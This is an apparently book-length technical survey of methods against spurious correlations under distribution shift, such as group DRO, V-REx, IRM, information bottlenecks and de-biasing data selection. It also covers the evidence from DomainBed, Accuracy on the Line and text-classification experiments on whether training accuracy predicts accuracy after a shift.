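*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) minimises the highest risk over the training environments. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) point out that this is equivalent to minimising the highest risk over all mixtures of those environments. In the two-bit task, every mixture has a colour error rate between 10% and 20%, and the solution is the Bayes classifier for the hardest case, 20%. This classifier gives colour log-odds of 1.39, less than ERM's 1.73 but more than the digit's 1.10, so its decision still follows the colour. In their experiment on Colored MNIST, group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy in training and 22.3% on the test set, hardly better than ERM's 17.1%.

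The result changes if training includes an environment where the correlation reverses. If colour is wrong 90% of the time in that environment, the colour rule's highest error rate rises to 90%, while the digit rule's stays at 25%. Some mixture of the three environments then has colour wrong half the time, and the optimal invariant predictor is the Bayes classifier for that mixture. The invariant predictor has the same risk in every environment, so any other predictor, which has a higher log loss on the mixture, must also have a higher log loss in at least one environment. The invariant predictor is therefore the exact solution of group DRO.

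This holds however small the reversed environment is. If it contributes only 1% of the pictures, colour predicts the wrong label in about 16% of the pooled data, and ERM still classifies by colour. Group DRO gives that 1% as much weight as necessary, although a small sample makes the estimate of its risk unreliable.

In the normal model, a single exact reversal is enough to remove the preference, however many non-invariant features there are. If the variances match, mixing equal parts of an environment with background mean $\mu_e$ and one with mean $-\mu_e$ gives cows and camels the same distribution of backgrounds. IRM would need more than $d_e$ environments. But every non-invariant feature has to reverse. If the label's correlation with grass reverses and its correlation with cloud does not, cloud still lowers the risk in both environments.

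### Balancing the groups

A developer without a reversed environment can build one from the exceptions in the training data, such as pictures of cows on sand. This requires *group labels*, which record each picture's non-invariant feature as well as its class.

In the pooled two-bit data, colour is wrong in 15% of the pictures. Giving each of these pictures 5.7 times the weight of the others makes colour wrong half the time in the weighted data. Because the errors in digit and colour are independent given the label, colour then adds no information about the label beyond what the digit gives, and ERM finds the optimal invariant predictor. The earlier argument does not apply because the weights differ between pictures within an environment.

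Group labels specify which feature the classifier should ignore, so someone has to identify that feature in advance. If annotators record grass but not clouds, using clouds can still lower the classifier's training risk on the balanced data.

Example weights may also lose their effect in a large network. They do not change the max-margin classifier, so a network that separates the training data and trains for long enough may end up with much the same solution as it would without them. Deleting ordinary pictures changes the data itself, but in the two-bit example it leaves only 30% of the training data.

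Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keep the featurizer of an ordinarily trained network and train only a new final classifier on group-balanced data. A small balanced set can be enough because the final layer has few parameters. The method needs group labels for that set but not for the original training data.

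Retraining the final linear classifier on balanced data removes the preference if the featurizer has kept the invariant features separate from the others. For example, if the featurizer outputs the digit bit and the colour bit separately, retraining sets the weight on colour to zero. If it has merged them into a single score, no linear classifier can separate them again.

### Penalising differences in risk

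Krueger and colleagues' own proposal, *V-REx*, penalises the variance of the training risks. With averaged risks, the objective is

$$\frac1E\sum_e R^e(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

This objective can improve when the risk in the easiest environment rises, so the argument about increasing objectives does not apply to it. It requires each example's environment but not group labels.

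Under the 0-1 loss, the colour rule has an average risk of 0.15 and a variance of $0.05^2=0.0025$. The digit rule has an average of 0.25 and no variance. V-REx therefore prefers the digit rule if

$$\lambda>\frac{0.25-0.15}{0.0025}=40.$$

(In their formula, Krueger and colleagues add the risks instead of averaging them, which doubles the threshold to 80.)

This calculation compares two fixed rules, but training can also reduce the weight on colour gradually. With the halved square loss, the best predictor in the two-bit task is a weighted sum of the bits:

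| $\lambda$ | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Average training loss | Loss when colour is wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.242 | 0.681 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.558 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.353 | 0.402 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The decision switches from colour to digit at a $\lambda$ of about 31, but no finite $\lambda$ removes colour completely. This is because adding a small weight $w$ on colour to the invariant predictor lowers the average risk in proportion to $w$ and raises the variance only in proportion to $w^2$.

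Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, change the penalty slightly. As Rosenfeld and colleagues describe it, they take the square root of the variance. The penalty is then proportional to $w$ as well, and in this example any $\lambda$ of at least 7 removes colour exactly. With two environments and $\lambda=7$, the objective equals

$$4R^{\mathrm{high}}-3R^{\mathrm{low}},$$

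where $R^{\mathrm{high}}$ is the larger of the two risks. Since risk is a linear function of the colour's error rate, this is the risk in an imaginary environment where colour is wrong $4\times20\%-3\times10\%=50\%$ of the time. The penalty thus extrapolates the difference between the environments until colour is uninformative.

Krueger and colleagues also propose *MM-REx*, which uses such negative weights explicitly. It minimises the largest weighted sum of the environments' risks, where the weights add up to 1 and each must exceed some negative limit. Both methods assume that new environments will differ from the old ones in the same direction as the old ones differ from each other, but by a larger amount.

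On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy and MM-REx 66.1%, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. These runs used the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen with access to the test environment. Krueger and colleagues also tried a version of Colored MNIST from DomainBed, a suite of tests for generalisation to new environments, and chose the settings using held-out data from the training environments. V-REx then reached 52.1%, ERM 52.0% and IRM 51.8%.

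The settings also mattered in tests on three variants of Colored MNIST, where the mix of classes, digits or shades differed between environments. The tests covered 340 random settings. With strong imbalance, IRM never did better than chance. V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials on the three variants, so it outperformed IRM but still failed in most trials.

### When equal risks point to the wrong predictor

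Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can identify the causal predictor in a linear regression. They assume that the inputs include all causes of the target, that the noise in the target stays the same, and that each input takes three distinct values set by an experimenter. For any other predictor, equal squared losses would require those values to solve a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions.

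V-REx relies on the assumption that the noise in the target does not vary between environments. In the earlier regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, this noise does vary, so predicting from the cause $X_1$ gives a square loss of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Using the effect $X_2$ as the prediction gives a loss of 1 in both. V-REx's objective is therefore lower for the effect at every $\lambda$, because both the average loss and its variance across environments are lower. IRM's constraint rules out the effect, because the best coefficient on $X_2$ alone is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. Krueger and colleagues report that their method performs poorly when the noise in the target varies.

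V-REx can fail even when the noise is constant. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their IRM theorems to V-REx. Their first corollary assumes that there are no more environments than non-invariant features, that the background means are linearly independent and that all variances are equal. Under these conditions, some predictor that uses non-invariant features has a lower V-REx objective than the optimal invariant predictor for every $\lambda$, including $\lambda = \infty$.

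When the variances are equal, the penalty does not remove the preference for the earlier classifier that combines the animal with the mixture of grass and cloud. That classifier has the same risk in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

Their second corollary drops the equal variances and considers a predictor that uses only the background, under the 0-1 loss. The construction solves

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e\,\tilde\mu\qquad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

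with $\sigma_e$ where the construction for IRM had $\sigma_e^2$. For balanced or unbalanced classes, predicting the sign of $p^\top z_e$ then gives the error rate $F(-\tilde\mu)$ in every environment. With $\alpha=\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$ as before, this is lower than the error rate of the optimal invariant predictor if

$$\tilde\mu>\alpha+\frac{|\beta_0|}{2\alpha}.$$

For background means $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ with variances 1 and 2, the solution is $p\approx(0.44,\,0.90)$ with $\tilde\mu\approx2.22$, so the background predictor has an error rate of 1.3% in both environments and 98.7% after a reversal. This mixture would fail IRM's constraint, because its best coefficient is 4.43 in the first environment and 3.13 in the second. The mixture that passes IRM's constraint has error rates of 5.8% and 1.3%, so V-REx would penalise it. Which background mixture passes therefore depends on the objective,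 but with too few environments, one passes under each objective.

The second corollary is less directly relevant to training because networks minimise the logistic loss, and two classifiers with equal error rates can have different logistic losses.

V-REx also fails to rule out the non-linear predictor that ignores the background only inside balls around the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the variance of this predictor's 0-1 risks is at most $p^2/4$, where $p$ is again the share of training pictures outside the balls. That variance is as negligible as the predictor's IRM penalty.

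### Extrapolating IRM's penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) applies the extrapolation to IRMv1's penalty. That penalty squares an average gradient, so it is not a linear function of the data distribution, and weighted sums of it do not correspond to new environments. The method therefore squares each example's gradient before averaging. It then penalises either the highest value over extrapolated mixtures or the sum of the values plus their variance across environments. Like V-REx, it uses only environment labels.

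In the two-bit task with the square loss, the new per-example penalty is 0.19 in both environments for the optimal invariant predictor, because a quarter of its predictions are confidently wrong. For the ERM rule, it is 0.10 in one environment and 0.18 in the other. Without extrapolation, the new penalty would therefore favour ERM over the invariant predictor, and only the extrapolation discourages the use of colour.

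The experiments show moderate gains. On a synthetic regression with two similar environments, the version with extrapolated mixtures reduced the error in the causal coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22. When the environments were more alike, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.01. With a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, ERM reached 30.9% test accuracy, IRMv1 reached 64.7%, and the version with a variance term reached 68.1%. On PACS, the version with a variance term reached 75.9%, slightly below ERM's 76.7%.

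### Limiting the information in the predictor

When the animal determines the label, the background gives no advantage in information, but many classifiers that use it still have zero training error. Ahuja and colleagues propose an *information bottleneck* to choose among them. Of all the predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint and have a sufficiently low average risk, they select the one whose output has the lowest entropy:

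$$\min_{\beta,\Phi}\ \sum_e h^e(\beta\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1E\sum_e R^e(\beta\circ\Phi)\le r\ \text{ and IRM's constraint.}$$

Here $h^e$ is the entropy in environment $e$ and $r$ is a threshold that the developer sets. This method is IB-IRM. IB-ERM is the same method without IRM's constraint, so it does not need environment labels.

Suppose one bit for the animal equals the label, and a background bit matches the label 90% of the time. Any linear rule that gives the animal bit more weight than the background bit makes no training errors and satisfies IRM's constraint under the 0-1 loss, no matter how many environments there are. It fails only if the background can take more extreme values than in training. A featurizer that outputs both bits has an entropy of 1.02 nats, compared with 0.69 for one that outputs only the animal bit. Using only the background bit also gives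 an entropy of 0.69 nats, but has a 10% error rate. The animal bit alone therefore has the lowest entropy of any featurizer that allows classification without errors.

Entropy can also favour the wrong feature. In another example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label depends on whether two invariant bits differ, with some noise, and a single spurious bit predicts it better. The two invariant bits have an entropy of 1.39 nats and the spurious bit 0.69, so the bottleneck discards the invariant ones. IRM's constraint is then needed to exclude the spurious bit, whose reliability varies between environments. (A featurizer that computes whether the two bits differ could output this as one bit, which would remove the entropy disadvantage but not the higher risk.)

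Their theorem divides the cases in a similar way. Suppose the invariant features fully determine the label apart from unrelated noise, the background is a linear function of those features plus its own bounded noise, and no possible environment contains kinds of animal that are absent from training. Then both IB-ERM and IB-IRM find a predictor that works in every environment. If the background carries additional information about the target in a linear regression, IB-ERM fails, but IB-IRM succeeds with more than $2d$ suitably varied environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

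In practice, they replace the entropy with the variance of the output and add it to IRMv1 as a second penalty. If the average output is zero, the variance penalty is the same as the penalty on $f(x)^2$ that Puli and colleagues used to discourage large margins. It also speeds up training. In the example with a 90% match and an exponential loss, the weight on the background falls to 0.001 times the weight on the animal, while ERM's ratio is still at least 0.09 after the same training time.

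The synthetic tests partly agree with the theorem:

| Task | Environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant features determine the label | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Invariant features determine the label | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Background adds information | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Background adds information | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

The entries are test error rates. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM to developers who do not know which kind of task they have, but with six environments it failed almost completely on the first kind. They suggest better tuning for similar shortfalls on image data, but developers would again have to decide which data to tune on.

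IB-ERM would select the mixture of grass and cloud over the animal whatever the weight of its variance penalty. At any given output variance, a score based on the mixture, $p^\top z_e$, has a higher average margin and less spread than one based on the animal, and therefore a lower logistic loss.

### Finding the exceptions without group labels

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) select a better training set without group labels. They first train a network to be as biased as possible by giving more weight after each pass through the data to the examples it already fits well. They then freeze this network and train a second one, adding the second network's outputs to the log of the first network's probabilities.

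In the two-bit task, if the first network outputs colour's log-odds, the combined loss is lowest when the second adds the digit's log-odds of 1.10. The second network is then the optimal invariant predictor. Earlier methods use this kind of correction to train the final classifier, but Fazla and Hashemi use it only to score the examples. They select examples with a high loss under the biased first network, which are likely to be exceptions, and fill the remaining places according to the second network's losses. They then train an ordinary network on the selected tenth of the data.

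They compared the worst-group accuracy of several methods on Waterbirds, on a set of coloured digits in which the colour fits the class 99.5% of the time, and on two other image collections:

| Training method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, balanced classes | none | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| ERM, balanced groups | training and validation | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
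| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 58.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| ERM on the selected tenth | none | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The scores for group DRO and last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and the coloured digits come from other papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gaps. Fazla and Hashemi ran the methods on the other two datasets themselves, three times each, with standard deviations mostly between one and four points.

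Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about nine points and left average accuracy at 98%. The bird determines the label, so a classifier can ignore the background without losing accuracy. Training on the selected tenth raised worst-group accuracy by a similar amount but lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%.

Group DRO gained almost nothing on the coloured digits, even though it used group labels. This may be because a large network can memorise the few exceptions, after which even the worst group has a low training loss.

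The selection method also cannot have balanced the coloured digits. Colour fails to match the class in only 0.5% of the data, so even if the selected tenth includes all of these exceptions, colour still matches the class in at least 95% of it. Part of the gain may come from a smaller majority with fewer hard cases, which would reduce the geometric skew.

Without environment or group labels, the method needs an assumption to tell the two kinds of feature apart. In the pooled two-bit data, digit and colour differ only in how often they are wrong, and nothing there reveals which of them will change. Fazla and Hashemi assume that networks learn the spurious feature first. In their simplified model of training, this happens if

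$$s_{\mathrm{spurious}}\,(2a-1)>s_{\mathrm{core}},$$

where $s$ is the strength of a feature and $a$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature fits the label. With $a=0.9$, the spurious feature must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the invariant one. If a network learned the animal first, the same procedure would treat the animal as the bias and select the pictures in which it is hardest to recognise.

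## On real data, does a better training score mean a worse score elsewhere?

Most of the methods in the previous section have settings, such as the penalty weight $\lambda$, that a developer has to choose by comparing trained networks on some data. If those data come from the training environments, the comparison again favors networks that use non-invariant features, which is the preference the method was supposed to remove.

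Whether a better training score means a worse score elsewhere depends on the shift. On most natural image benchmarks, networks that do better in the training environments also do better in new ones. The opposite happens when a cue that helped in training becomes misleading in the new environments, and researchers have shown this mostly on data they built or resampled for the purpose.

### Choosing between classifiers on held-out data

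Testing a network on examples held out from training reveals memorisation, as in the linear task of Puli and colleagues. But when those examples come from the training environments, they follow the same joint distribution as the training examples, so on Colored MNIST a classifier that uses colour still scores better on them than one that ignores it.

In the two-bit version, the colour rule is right and the digit rule wrong on 21.25% of pictures, and the reverse is true on 11.25%. The colour rule therefore scores higher about 95% of the time on 100 held-out pictures, and almost always on 1,000.

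In the original Colored MNIST experiment from 2019, the mean accuracies over ten runs were:

| Network | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Kamath and colleagues point out that "Invariant Risk Minimization", the paper that introduced IRM, chose the IRM network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest, and set ERM's options arbitrarily. So 66.9% is the accuracy IRM can reach when the developer already has labelled pictures with the colours reversed.

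To see what happens without such pictures, Kamath and colleagues noted which of their networks with random settings had the best objective on the training environments. (For IRMv1, this objective included the penalty with a weight of a million.) On the original task, choosing this way would select a network with a notably higher test loss than always predicting 0. Better networks were available, since IRMv1 networks generally had much lower test losses than ERM networks, but choosing by the training objective missed them.

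Comparing losses instead of accuracies does not avoid the problem. Lopez-Paz cites a 2026 result by Veličković and colleagues that choosing models by likelihood, which is the same as choosing by log loss, can favour the less accurate model on shifted data.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) made the choice of settings part of the comparison between methods. The first version of its test suite, DomainBed, appeared in July 2020 with nine training methods and seven image collections. For each collection, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment and trained on the others, with 20 random settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

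They chose among the settings in three ways. The simplest was to pool held-out pictures from the training environments. Another was to leave out each training environment in turn, train on the rest, and average the accuracies on the environments left out. Finally, they used held-out pictures from the hidden environment itself, which they call an *oracle* because a developer would not have them. When the hidden environment was the one where colour is wrong 90% of the time, the test accuracies on Colored MNIST were:

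| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Training environments left out in turn | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| Held-out pictures from the hidden environment | 30.0% | 37.4% | 65.2% |

The colour rule gets exactly 10% accuracy in this environment. The oracle and the simplest method selected networks from the same random search, so that search produced IRM networks that mostly ignored colour. Other networks scored better on held-out pictures from the training environments.

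Colour predicts the label in both training environments, so leaving one out favours the colour rule, even though this seems closer to the real task. A colour rule learned in one environment is 80% or 90% accurate in the other, while the digit rule is only 75% accurate.

This way of choosing also fails when the reversed environment is among the training data. Suppose the hidden environment is the one where colour is wrong 10% of the time. A network trained only on the environment with 20% wrong colours learns the colour rule and is 10% accurate in the reversed environment. A network trained only on the reversed environment learns the opposite rule and is 20% accurate in the environment with 20% wrong colours. The average accuracy is 15%, while a network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the comparison favours settings under which training fails. This probably explains why ERM's accuracy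 in the hidden environment was only 46.0%.

With settings chosen on held-out training pictures, ERM reached 72.7% in the same case. Colour is wrong in 55% of the pooled training pictures, so ERM follows the digit without any penalty. It also reached 73.2% when the environment with 20% wrong colours was hidden. The averages of about 52% for ERM and IRM in the previous section combine these good results with the 10% accuracy after a reversal.

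On the other six collections, ERM averaged higher than IRM: 69.5% against 68.4% with settings chosen on the training environments, and 70.7% against about 69% with the oracle. IRM's small lead in the oracle average over all seven collections, 69.2% against 68.9%, comes entirely from Colored MNIST. When settings were chosen the same way, no method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point.

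Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest one reason is that, in the other collections, a new environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels, since a horse is still a horse in a sketch. If so, a penalty on changes in that relation has little to remove. They attribute ERM's strong results to a larger network, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures), careful tuning and more training data in one collection. ERM scored 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. They add that competing methods might gain from the same techniques.

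The wildlife photographs, which come from the cameras that Beery and colleagues studied, are a partial exception. ERM's accuracy at a hidden location rose from 47.2% to 52.7% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the oracle to choose the settings. They chose on one part of the hidden data and measured accuracy on another, so the gain is not just a lucky fit to the pictures used for choosing. The best network for the old locations was therefore often not the best for a new one, though the difference is far smaller than on Colored MNIST.

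These results are from 2020, and later tests did not establish that invariant methods work better. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work on text. On the 2021 WILDS benchmark, a collection of tasks with naturally occurring shifts, IRM did not consistently outperform ordinary training. In a 2021 study of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), IRM helped little when text genres served as environments, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

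In 2026, Zhou and colleagues still describe the record as mixed, and they recommend measuring how much the environments differ before blaming the method. For each feature, they calculate the correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest from the highest. Their measure is the median of these differences over all features. In the two-bit task, the digit's correlation is 0.5 in both training environments, and colour's is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. The differences are 0 and 0.2, so the median is 0.1. But a median can miss a single harmful feature. If colour were one of 100 features and the other 99 had the same correlation in every environment, the measure would be zero.

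### Accuracies that rise together

The broadest evidence against a general trade-off comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, for which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large image networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution and on data from a shifted one, then plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale. This scale replaces an accuracy $a$ by $F^{-1}(a)$, where $F$ is again the standard normal distribution function, so 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1.

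On many shifts, the points lay close to a rising straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation for a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 and 99.6% for a newly collected version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It explained 98.4% for satellite images, with models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested on the worst-scoring region from 2016 to 2018. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, it explained 88.1% among networks first trained on ImageNet, but only 53.6% among networks trained from scratch.

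More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. The line usually lay below the diagonal, so the models lost accuracy on the shifted data. A network can therefore rely on the background, make more mistakes in new places because of it, and still do better there than weaker networks.

The pattern has exceptions. For Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to detect tumours, the shifted data come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the familiar hospitals could not tell which of these models would fail on the new one.

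Miller and colleagues explain the straight line with a version of the normal model. The two labels are equally common, and the features have mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In the new environment the mean and the standard deviation become

$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive numbers and $\Delta$ is a random direction. They prove that a linear classifier chosen independently of $\Delta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

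$$\left|F^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}F^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{train}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. With many features the right side is close to zero. If $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 95% accuracy in training has about 87.5% in the new environment, and one with 80% has about 72%.

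The proof works because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights, so moving the means along it hardly changes the score. Reversing the background moves the means along the direction that the background part of the classifier uses, not a random one. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the relation can break down when an adversary who knows the models picks $\Delta$. It can also break down without an adversary if all the models have learned the same background cue and that cue reverses.

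The model also explains one of the exceptions. The line explained only 44% of the variation when the noise added to CIFAR-10 images had equal strength in every direction, but 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The model predicts this improvement because noise with matching covariance changes the spread of the data by the same factor in every direction.

### Which models the comparison includes

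Whether the two accuracies rise together also depends on how the compared models differ. Suppose the labels are balanced and the data has an invariant feature (the animal) with mean 1 and a background feature with mean 2, both with variance 1. Each classifier gives the animal a weight of 1, but the weight on the background varies. Some classifiers also pick up irrelevant noise, as a poorly trained network might.

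| Weight on background | Irrelevant noise | Accuracy in training environment | Accuracy after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | none | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| 0.25 | doubles the spread of the score | 76.7% | 59.6% |
| 2 (Bayes classifier) | none | 98.7% | 9.0% |

Removing the noise from the classifier with background weight 0.25 raises both accuracies, by 16 and 9 points. Raising the background weight from 0 to 0.25 increases one accuracy and lowers the other. A researcher who compares networks of very different quality, all trained by ERM, will mostly see differences of the first kind, where both accuracies move in the same direction.

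Teney and colleagues made a similar objection in 2022, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* ("ID" means "in distribution"). They reported inverse relations on several real datasets and argued that earlier studies could have missed them by comparing too narrow a selection of models. Where the relation is inverse, a study that selects models by accuracy on the training distribution will miss the ones that do best on shifted data. They claim that inverse relations sometimes occur, which is compatible with the rising lines that Miller and colleagues found on many other shifts.

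Miller and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether improving accuracy on the training distribution is the only or best way to improve accuracy on shifted data. Training on other data can move models off the line. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lay closer to the diagonal than networks trained on CIFAR-10, so part of the usual drop in accuracy seems to come from training on CIFAR-10. After further training on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet networks returned to the line.

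### All features or only causal ones?

A more direct test is to remove the non-causal features by hand. Nastl and Hardt did this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). For each of 16 prediction tasks on tabular data from areas such as health, employment and education, they chose the features that plausibly influence the target. Predictors that used all the features were more accurate than those that used only the causal ones, both in the training domain and in new domains. Using only the causal features also did not reduce the drop in accuracy between the training domain and the new ones.

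This is strong evidence about the shifts in those tasks, but it does not contradict the worst-case argument. The shifts may be too small for ignoring non-invariant features to help. The causal features in a table are also not the same as the invariant features of the theory. If the table leaves out an important cause, the relation between the remaining causes and the target can change between domains too. A predictor that uses only those causes then gives up useful information without achieving a constant risk across domains.

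In their 2025 paper *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. When these conditions hold, the rising line disappears. Most of the popular benchmarks they examine still show the line, and they conclude that such benchmarks are unsuited to testing robustness against spurious correlations.

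If they are right, ERM's success in DomainBed is little evidence of how it performs when a correlation reverses. A benchmark with natural shifts is still useful to developers. If most of the shifts researchers have collected are harmless in this sense, harmful ones may be rare in practice, or the collections may have missed them. A developer who expects only the kinds of shift in these collections has little reason to give up training accuracy. But average benchmark results are a poor guide for a hospital or wildlife survey where relying on a wrong cue would do serious harm.

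### Text classifiers with a cue that reverses

Grunenwald and colleagues tested the trade-off on text with cues they could control. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They kept the model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers, so ERM and IRMv1 had the same features and the same number of weights to train. The three tasks were to predict whether readers would find an Amazon book review helpful, which topic a news article covers (AG News), and whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance (IMDB).

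They created the cue in three ways. In the *label-generated* version, a word inserted throughout the text agrees with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the *confounding* version, a hidden coin flip influences the label, and the inserted cue copies the coin flip with an error rate of 1% or 10%. In the *selection* version, they left out some texts so that an existing feature matches the label in 70% or 90% of the rest. In the test data the cue is fully inverted, which is a harsher test than the 90% inversion in Colored MNIST.

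| Cue | Texts | ERM, held-out | IRM, held-out | ERM, cue inverted | IRM, cue inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| | AG News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| | IMDB | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| | AG News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| | IMDB | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
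| Selection | Amazon | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| | AG News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| | IMDB | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

In all nine cases, ERM does better on held-out texts from the training distribution and IRM does better after the inversion, so a developer who chose between them on the held-out texts would pick ERM. The size of ERM's lead on those texts is a poor guide to how far it falls behind after the inversion. On the IMDB texts, ERM leads by 2.2 points with both the label-generated and the confounding cue, but after the inversion it trails IRM by 58.1 points with one cue and 6.9 with the other.

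These accuracies were measured on held-out texts, so they do not directly show that the cue lowered the training risk. Accuracy on the training texts is probably similar, because the classifier is linear and was trained on tens of thousands of texts. Training minimises log loss rather than accuracy, but of the recent experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that minimising training risk favours the cue.

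Grunenwald and colleagues also made the labels noisier while leaving the cue unchanged. As the noise increased, ERM relied more on the cue, as expected when the other features carry less information about the label, while IRM changed little. They then varied the difference in the cue's strength between the two environments. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the cue, and its accuracy after the inversion tended to rise as the difference grew. With no difference, IRM cannot detect that the cue is unstable, so it behaves like ERM.

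### Less artificial cues

The same study used Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a typically male profession with a typically female one and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. They also added 25% label noise. When they fully inverted the link between gender and profession at test time, ERM averaged 43.35% accuracy and IRM averaged 78.78% over ten pairs of professions.

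IRM's advantage was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (72.3% against ERM's 28.3%) than for the five least similar (85.3% against 58.4%). When the text separates the professions well, ERM gains less by using gender. For attorneys and paralegals, though, IRM only raised the accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing. These accuracies were measured after the inversion, so they are evidence of reliance on gender but not of a lower training risk.

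In another test, the cue was the name of an actor in a film review. They inserted a name into 5% of the reviews, with Morgan Freeman as the sign of a positive review and Adam Sandler as the sign of a negative one. The name always matched the sentiment in one training environment and matched it 85% of the time in the other. They then scored each test review without an inserted name, with a matching name and with a misleading one:

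| Method | Held-out accuracy | No name added | Matching name | Misleading name | All test conditions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.5% | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| IRMv1, $\lambda=100$ | 73.3% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

Comparing results for matching and misleading names shows that ERM relies on the cue. IRMv1 is more stable, but at the expense of accuracy on unaltered reviews, and ERM is ahead over all the test conditions together. A smaller penalty of $\lambda=10$ gave 74.5%, slightly above ERM, but left more reliance on the cue. So the network with the better held-out score did worse only where the name was misleading. Which of the two is preferable would depend on how often that happens in use.

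The researchers set the strength of the cue in each environment themselves, even where the cue came from real text. They also kept the language model fixed. They note that a fully trained network has more freedom to satisfy the IRMv1 penalty while still using the cue, as in the constructions of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and they leave testing such a network to future work.

### Cues that every training source shares

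Some cues have the same relation to the label in every training source. The result for environments with equal cue strength applies to these cues, so comparing the sources cannot identify them.

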